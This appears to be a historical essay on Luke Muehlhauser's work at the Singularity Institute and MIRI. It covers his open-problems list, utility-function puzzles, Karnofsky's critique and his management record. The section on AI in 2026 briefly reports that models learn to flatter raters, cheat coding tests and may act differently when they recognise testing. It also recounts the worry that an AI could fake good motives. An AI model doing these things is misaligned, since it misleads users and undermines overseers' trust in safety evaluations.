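A commenter on the LessWrong announcement objected that a textbook error in machine learning did not amount to a fundamental problem. Muehlhauser disagreed, calling it a textbook error "that has not yet been solved". The commenter asked what he meant, since people routinely solve it in practice, which is why it is in the textbooks. The commenter was right about the tank example, because researchers can photograph more tanks in sunshine. But that remedy depends on collecting the cases that matter, and nobody can collect examples from a world that does not exist yet. Muehlhauser's worry about a reshaped world was therefore stronger, although the commenter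 noted that it applies to human judgment as well.

### Twenty-nine open problems

In *So You Want to Save the World* (2011), Muehlhauser tried to list the work these risks called for. He wrote it after the Institute made him executive director in November 2011, so it cannot have helped him get the job. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, from 10 December, he said the Institute still had to write up its technical problems. Under Anissimov's *A Brief Summary of Recent Happenings at the Singularity Institute* (2011), posted the next day, he commented that staff were still working towards a document on open problems. He also joked in the Q&A that mathematicians and computer scientists would save the world, not heroes with incredible strength, and he reused the joke to open *So You Want to Save the World*. MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report,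 December 2011* (2012) lists the post among his work for that month, and a Hacker News user, inetsee (2011), linked to it on 28 December. He had already listed some of the post's questions in a September 2011 interview.

The post has 29 questions: 10 about safe designs, or "architectures", 7 about safe goals, and 12 about strategy, such as how to reduce the risk of an arms race. Muehlhauser wrote that machine superintelligence "will determine the future of our planet" this century. One reader thought this sounded very certain, given that Muehlhauser went on to say that the problems were poorly defined. Muehlhauser also told most readers that they could help best by donating to an organisation such as his own, which was then running its winter fundraiser.

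One of the architecture questions is how a machine can keep its goal when its understanding of the world changes. A utility function scores how desirable each possible state of the world is, so it has to describe those states in terms of some theory. The researcher Peter de Blanc had pointed out that the function may make no sense once the machine adopts a better theory.

To take an invented example, suppose a machine's theory recognises only living people, who score 1, and dead people, who score 0. It then learns that a computer could emulate a human brain in full detail, which its utility function does not cover. An obvious repair is to translate each new state $s'$ into the old states $s$ and take an average:

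$$U_{\text{new}}(s')=\sum_{s}P(s\mid s')\,U_{\text{old}}(s)$$

Here $P(s\mid s')$ is the machine's confidence that the new state counts as the old one. If it is 10% confident that an emulation counts as a living person, each emulation scores 0.1. If 1,000 emulations need as much energy as one person, they score 100 against the person's 1, so the machine can raise its score by replacing people with computers. If its confidence is zero, it has no reason to keep any emulations running. The choice of translation matters as much as the original goal, and the original goal does not determine it. Muehlhauser wrote that de Blanc had pointed towards some solutions, but that they needed more work.

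Another question is how to derive a utility function from what people want. Muehlhauser cited a 1979 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky as evidence that people's wants are inconsistent. Most of their subjects preferred a certain prize of 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but most also preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, these preferences mean:

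$$u(3000)>0.8\,u(4000)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2\,u(4000)>0.25\,u(3000)$$

Multiplying the second inequality by four gives $0.8\,u(4000)>u(3000)$, which contradicts the first. No utility function fits both choices.

Economists and computer scientists could infer preferences from behaviour, but only over a narrow range. Muehlhauser's pluralistic moral reductionism did not help either, because it starts from definitions that people can already state. He suggested letting people reason about their preferences for a very long time, perhaps as fast-running emulations, until they reached reflective equilibrium, an idea he had treated with suspicion in his metaethics posts. He also thought that research on emulation might produce dangerous brain-like AI before it produced emulations.

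Muehlhauser covered so many technical subjects that he made at least one mistake. He named the "5-and-10 problem" as a bug in timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's account of rational choice. When someone asked what it was, he passed on an explanation, but another commenter said it described a different problem. In the correct version, an agent choosing between $5 and $10 supposes that it takes the $5. It knows that it always takes the larger sum, so it concludes that $5 must be more than $10, and takes the $5. Another commenter was surprised by the mistake because Muehlhauser normally understood his sources well.

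A more serious difficulty with the list was that progress on many of its problems would help people build any powerful AI, including an unfriendly one. A reader of *Open problems related to the singularity draft 1*, an earlier version, noticed this. Muehlhauser agreed in the finished post and asked which problems were safe to discuss. He thought the work was necessary anyway, because without it people could build only the unfriendly kind.

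In 2012 he acknowledged that the post mapped broad categories of questions without explaining the Institute's technical research agenda. He thought much of that agenda should stay secret, for the same reason one might hide the DNA sequence of an artificial supervirus. In *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan* (2012), he wrote that the post had clarified the open problems "to some degree", and that an upcoming sequence by Yudkowsky would clarify them further.

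He also wrote for academics. He and Anna Salamon wrote the chapter "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" for *The Singularity Hypothesis*, a 2012 Springer book that also included a reply by Robin Hanson. While the chapter was under review, he asked LessWrong for comments in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*. Muehlhauser and Salamon reviewed the evidence that people have a substantial chance of creating human-level AI before 2100, and that vastly superhuman AI could well follow. They argued that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one could bring enormous benefits. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, written for the same book, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) used moral psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are complex and hard to specify.

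### The programme and AI in 2026

*So You Want to Save the World* is now marked "very out-of-date". The strategy questions were the first to lose priority. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant favoured technical research, partly because it attracted more intelligent people and partly because some strategic insights would come only from trying to build the systems. According to *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, MIRI later wanted agents that reliably learn what to value, because beneficial behaviour is so difficult to specify concretely. Muehlhauser had included "value learners" in his list, so that part of it remained current.

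AI companies now teach values to their models too, but with methods closer to the ones Muehlhauser doubted. They first train a large neural network to predict text, then ask people which of two answers is better. In one common method, a second network learns to give each answer a score $r$, using this formula for how often people will prefer answer A to answer B:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

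An answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of comparisons. Further training pushes the model towards high-scoring answers. Some companies also write down principles and have a model judge answers by them.

This method avoids the problem of inconsistent preferences by treating the inconsistencies as noise. If two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, the best-fitting scores for all three are equal. Engineers therefore always get a utility function of sorts, even when people have no consistent preference for it to represent.

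Muehlhauser's weakest assumption, in hindsight, was that machines would be literal. He expected them to act only on precise specifications, so programmers would have to define happiness before a machine could promote it. Today's models learn from vast amounts of human writing and usually interpret vague requests the way people mean them. Muehlhauser could fairly reply that a machine can understand what people want without being motivated by it, and that he was writing about superintelligence. But the difficulty has moved from defining human values to making sure that a model acts on them.

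His preference for transparent machines with explicit utility functions has had little influence on the companies either. In MIRI's FAQ, he warned that machines built instead with neural networks and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, might have no "slot" for a goal, and that the goals they ended up with could be very hard to predict. Both techniques are central to current AI, and researchers still can't read a model's goals from its network.

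The kind of error in the tank story also persists. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so models can learn to flatter them. Models trained to program by passing automatic tests sometimes find ways to cheat. Developers correct the cases they find, as the commenter would have expected, but new ones keep appearing. Muehlhauser had also warned that a weak AI with bad motives might fake good ones until it was powerful, which would make safety tests unreliable. Researchers have since found that some models can recognize when they are being tested and may behave differently, though this alone does not prove that a model has bad motives.

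The intelligence explosion is harder to judge. A reader of the 2011 draft argued that people and computers already designed computers together, and expected the machines' share of the work to grow gradually, without a sudden take-off at human level. So far, that prediction has been closer to what has happened. AI models now do much of the programming at the companies that build them, while people direct the work and check the results. But Good's argument is about what happens once machines can do the work without people.

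## How did a LessWrong author become executive director within a year?

Muehlhauser first contacted the Singularity Institute, for which he wrote his FAQ on AI risk, early in 2011 and was running it by November. In his December 2011 video Q&A, he recalled that while living in Los Angeles he had assumed he "wasn't special enough" to apply even as an unpaid visiting fellow. Louie Helm, who volunteered for the Institute, called him on Skype and talked him into applying. Muehlhauser said he became director within nine months of getting in touch, so the first contact probably came in February or March, a month or two after his first LessWrong post.

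### Visiting fellow and researcher

Muehlhauser moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in April 2011 and began work as a visiting fellow. He co-organised and taught at a one-week Rationality Minicamp, and taught some sessions of a nine-week Rationality Boot Camp. Yudkowsky described the Minicamp as well received. A commenter on the December Q&A complained that the Institute kept finding excuses not to publish figures on whether its boot camps worked.

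Muehlhauser also spent over 100 hours working with everyone in the organisation on its first strategic plan, which the board approved. The Institute had gone eleven years without one. This was unusual work for an intern, and it probably taught him more about how the Institute ran than the camps did. A year later he wrote that in April 2011 he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate, because he "could see it from the inside and it wasn't pretty".

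That summer, Yudkowsky asked LessWrong's readers for money to employ Muehlhauser. He wrote that the Institute "desperately needs someone who is not me who can write cognitive-science-based ...". He expected anyone who had read LessWrong in the past few months to think "SIAI should hire Lukeprog!" Donors could write "Yay for Luke!" on their cheques, and a matching scheme doubled their gifts until 31 August. At that point the summer fundraiser had reached $31,000 of its $125,000 target.

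Yudkowsky was therefore hiring a writer, mostly on the evidence of Muehlhauser's posts. The work promised in the appeal was research papers, more articles on rationality, a report on unsolved problems in Friendly AI, talks at universities and technology companies, and the rest of the metaethics sequence. The appeal did not mention management. In September the Institute hired Muehlhauser as a researcher, along with Carl Shulman, who had written several papers for it as a volunteer. It also made Helm its director of development.

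### Why the board chose him

Muehlhauser had been a paid researcher for about two months when the Institute announced, on 7 November 2011 (UTC), that he was its executive director. The Institute needed someone to run it because its president, Michael Vassar, was starting a personalised medicine company. Vassar had proposed several months earlier to stop taking a salary, but he kept his title and continued making contacts for the Institute. Muehlhauser said in the Q&A that he was "the favorite choice for the job", but did not say who else the board had considered.

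The board does not seem to have published its reasons for appointing Muehlhauser, and he opposed publishing the minutes of its meetings. In *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, Muehlhauser (2015) wrote as he left the job that the board had asked him to take it and that he had been reluctant to give up research. He did not say why the board wanted him, though he gave a long list of reasons for choosing his successor, including technical ability, hard work and a talent for picking up new skills.

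The plan is most likely the missing reason. It had shown the board that Muehlhauser could get a scattered staff to agree on a document and finish it, and few others at the Institute seem to have wanted that kind of work. The Institute had not hired him with the directorship in mind. In a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique from May 2012, Yudkowsky wrote that the Institute had taken a risk by paying Muehlhauser to stay on, well before anyone knew he would become director.

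Others in that discussion disagreed about how deliberate the Institute had been. One claimed that the visiting fellows programme was largely meant to find people for useful roles, including replacements for the management. Another thought this was hindsight, because the programme's internal points system rewarded fellows for conference papers and LessWrong votes but gave no points for improving the organisation. When this commenter first offered to help the Institute directly, they were told that someone so competent should start another business instead.

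A third reader admired the board's nerve and thought hardly any established organisation would hand control to an untrained intern with no outside status. The reader did add, though, that it helped that Muehlhauser was "very tall and has good hair".

### Changing his mind about journals

Muehlhauser also changed his mind about the Institute's publishing once he worked there. In March 2011, before he was an intern, he wrote a LessWrong post urging it to publish in mainstream cognitive science journals. He thought this would make it look more credible and lead some donors to take it more seriously. Short, well-referenced papers would also save its staff from repeatedly answering the same questions. He also thought researchers elsewhere could understand the problems more easily, and perhaps help solve them, if the Institute wrote in the style they were used to.

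In April he posted *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*. He argued that articles Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom had put on websites seemed to have attracted more attention than their journal articles. He also wrote that journals disliked novelty, that their reviewers could be biased, and that preparing a paper for them took time, money and expertise. He thought the Institute could more easily collaborate with and influence established academics. In the Q&A he added that publication took four months to two years, and that much of the work went into polishing a paper after its author had worked out the important ideas.

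Muehlhauser's model for faster research was the Polymath Project, which the Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers started on his blog in 2009. Gowers invited anyone to help with an unsolved problem. After 37 days and 800 comments from 27 people, he was confident they had solved it. Muehlhauser said LessWrong's readers had done something similar, though more slowly, with Yudkowsky's open problems in decision theory.

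The comparison is weaker than it looks. Mathematicians can check a proof, but the forum had no agreed test for whether a new decision theory was correct, so it needed outside reviewers more than Gowers did. The Polymath participants also wrote up their proof, and the *Annals of Mathematics* published it in 2012.

His April reasons, mostly about cost, do not contradict his March reasons about credibility, but he had changed his mind about which mattered more. As director, he moved partway back toward his March view. By May 2012 he was promising more peer-reviewed publications that year than in all the Institute's previous years combined, and he had commissioned the philosopher Rachael Briggs to explain Yudkowsky's decision theory in a leading philosophy journal.

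### Doubts about the new director

Muehlhauser invited questions on LessWrong within hours of his appointment. A reader, JoshuaZ, asked whether it would look bad to have a director who had recently been an intern. "Not really", Muehlhauser answered, though he admitted that the speed of his promotion might be a problem. He said the Institute did not take a "pay your dues" approach and put hard-working, competent people where they could do the most good, provided they got on with others and cared about its mission. This is the closest thing to a public explanation of his appointment, though the same reasons could explain almost any promotion.

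Another reader, quartz, asked what Muehlhauser would do about the Institute's "perceived and actual lack of rigor". Muehlhauser first thought the question was about journals, but quartz wanted to own, within 15 years, a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI comparable to the standard works on causality and the theory of computation. Muehlhauser liked the idea, as long as the book did not explain how to build dangerous machines. He estimated that the Institute had 30 to 40 papers "just waiting to be written", because its staff had done the thinking but had no time to write it up. The 15 years end in December 2026, and no such standard textbook seems to exist.

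His answer did not satisfy one commenter, who argued that if the Institute was solving the most important problems in mathematics and philosophy, it should have some solutions to show. The commenter thought Yudkowsky's draft on decision theory was a step in the right direction but needed the discipline of submission to a journal. "I couldn't agree more", Muehlhauser replied. He said he talked almost non-stop at work about the need to publish, and that the lack of published research was a plausible reason for many people to reject the Institute.

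Someone else predicted that the Institute would consider any real progress too dangerous to release. The first commenter saw a dilemma in this because an organisation can't use its best work to attract researchers and donors if it keeps that work secret. Muehlhauser doubted that most of the work was so dangerous. But 30 or 40 unwritten papers are no easier for an outsider to assess than secret ones, so the criticism could not be settled by his estimate.

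Several people spent a good part of the discussion arguing about the staff's new habit of leaving out "the" before the Institute's name. One reader considered the phrase "at Singularity Institute" to be 2:1 evidence of a scam.

### Karnofsky's critique

Holden Karnofsky raised a more serious challenge on 11 May 2012. He was co-executive director of GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the best ones to donors. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the Institute. Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why he would not recommend it, and suggested that withholding money might serve the Institute's mission better than donating.

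Karnofsky's first objection was that even a "Friendly" superintelligence would be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if the Institute had a formal argument that its machine was safe and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first, and that on the Institute's own account a small error would be enough to cause disaster.

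Karnofsky then proposed an alternative he called "tool" AI, which calculates which action would best achieve some aim and shows people the result. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An "agent" makes the same calculation but carries out the action itself. Karnofsky thought programmers could usually choose freely between having a program display the result and having it act, and that a very intelligent tool could help people work out how to build a safe agent. It bothered him that the Institute had published practically nothing on the idea.

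Karnofsky also thought that the Institute's scenario required a sudden jump to general AI. If more limited programs changed the world first, a theory of Friendliness written in 2012 would be useless, like "trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use".

The rest of the critique was about the organisation. The Institute had few impressive endorsements, and its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational without having achieved much that would show it. They spent most of their time on things other than AI research. The Institute had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, about 22% of that year's budget of $541,080. Karnofsky had a generally positive impression of Muehlhauser and Helm and considered them a step forward, but thought they were too new to judge.

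### Muehlhauser's reply

Muehlhauser had read a draft of the critique before it appeared and agreed with much of it. In his full answer, *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser, 2012), posted on 10 July, he conceded that the Institute's arguments were often vague, that it had not tried hard to get endorsements, and that its leaders had often been "pretty irrational about organizational development". Two former employees had stolen money from the Institute, which had won judgments ordering them to repay all of it but had so far recovered only several thousand dollars.

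Muehlhauser was less willing to accept achievement as a test of rationality. He argued that rationality predicts success only weakly, and that inheriting a billion dollars is a more reliable way to succeed. His point about psychology is fair, but it leaves donors with no obvious way to check a claim to superior rationality, which was Karnofsky's complaint. Muehlhauser admitted that the staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality.

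On tool AI, Muehlhauser mostly relied on a separate reply by Yudkowsky, who argued that tools also have hidden dangers and that making them safe takes the same expertise. Muehlhauser's own argument was that agents are more powerful than tools, which gives teams an incentive to build them, so even if the first six teams carefully build tools, the seventh may build an agent. Karnofsky had already considered such a race and argued that a team reckless enough to launch an unsafe agent would not stop to apply a theory of Friendliness either.

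A systems administrator in the comments described a more ordinary route from tool to agent. When he wants something done, he writes a program that answers a question, and once its answers are reliable, he lets it act with as little human input as possible. AI companies have since done much the same, first selling chatbots that answer questions and then giving them the means to act. So Muehlhauser was right that tools would not stay tools. But the companies have gradually given their models more freedom and tested them along the way, which is closer to Karnofsky's advice than to launching a machine once, with a proof that it is safe.

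Muehlhauser answered the objection about a sudden jump by saying that the case for the Institute did not depend on one. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they will not necessarily do what people want, and that some research can improve the odds, so people should start on it now. He wanted the Institute to employ experts who could judge which research would stay relevant as AI changed. This argument is stronger than one that depends on an intelligence explosion, but it does not show that the Institute's staff were those experts. Karnofsky had seen no qualifications or achievements to suggest that they were.

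### *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*

Beneath the critique, Muehlhauser listed what had changed since the Institute hired him and Helm in September 2011. These are some of the items:

| Before September 2011 | By May 2012 |
|---|---|
| No donor database, or a very broken one | A comprehensive database |
| Very little direct management of staff | Muehlhauser meets each member of staff regularly |
| No staff worklogs | Staff share their worklogs with Muehlhauser, and he shares his with them and the board |
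| Managers ignore the accountant's recommendations | Managers are working with the accountant to carry them out |
| Thieves take $118,000 before anyone notices | Three or four people check the bank accounts regularly |

Muehlhauser said the list showed an organisation "finally reaching a 'basic' level", not a great one. A reader warned that critics might take the list as a boast that the organisation was no longer completely incompetent.

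Yudkowsky wrote that the improvements could not have happened without more money than the Institute used to have. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, writing that most of the improvements cost very little and that many came directly from a beginner's guide, *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*. He had no management experience when he took over. For almost every problem, he read what experts said, consulted people who had solved it before, and did what they told him. This was the research method of his early LessWrong posts, with the added step of acting on what he learned. When he telephoned the Institute's official advisors, most of them said nobody there had ever asked them for advice.

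But Yudkowsky had read the same book in 2000, when he was founding the Institute. He said he had known he could not run the organisation, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either. After they talked, Muehlhauser decided that some of Yudkowsky's apparent blunders had been harder to foresee than he had thought. Reading the book wasn't enough, and the Institute had lacked someone who would follow the book's advice week after week.

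A commenter who knew several small charities said they commonly take years to learn these things, and that the Institute had been quite normal. Someone else said that books can teach a charity to keep its accounts, but no book explains how to produce original technical research, which was the Institute's purpose.

### His record

Muehlhauser turned to that problem at the beginning of 2013, when he moved the Institute's focus from strategy to technical research. By then it had given up its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and it took the name MIRI that year. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, a transcript from October 2013, he explained that nobody else was going to make the technical progress, that academics responded better to technical work, and that other groups had taken over strategy, community-building and rationality training. Karnofsky, still sceptical,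 opened the meeting by saying that he often talked about MIRI's bad strategy with the other two guests, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic.

Muehlhauser handed over to Nate Soares, one of MIRI's researchers, on 1 June 2015. In an introduction that MIRI (2015) published, Soares wrote that it had "improved greatly under Luke's guidance". Krakovna (2015), in *MIRI's New Executive Director*, congratulated Muehlhauser on an "awesome job" on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Such praise is expected from a successor and a partner organisation, but Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* also credits him with making MIRI more professional and improving its reputation with donors.

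Soares gave more detail that June in *I am Nate Soares, AMA*, a question-and-answer thread on the EA Forum. He said the old Institute had made "obvious mistakes" and referred readers to Karnofsky's critique for examples. Muehlhauser had tried to pass on what he had learned from those mistakes. He advised Soares to automate or outsource routine work, tackle the biggest constraint first, and trust his own theories less than advice from people who had already done something similar. Soares also planned more contact with mainstream academics, though he thought Muehlhauser would probably have done the same.

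MIRI's research team had only three people at the time, with a fourth due to join in August. In three and a half years, Muehlhauser had done much more to repair the organisation than to expand its research.

He left for a research post at GiveWell, whose co-director had three years earlier advised people not to fund the Institute. He later worked at Open Philanthropy on grants for AI governance and policy, ran about four hiring rounds there, and published a list of tentative ideas for US AI policy. He has answered critics of Open Philanthropy's AI funding on the EA Forum under his old LessWrong username. *All of lukeprog's Comments + Replies* collects his remarks there.
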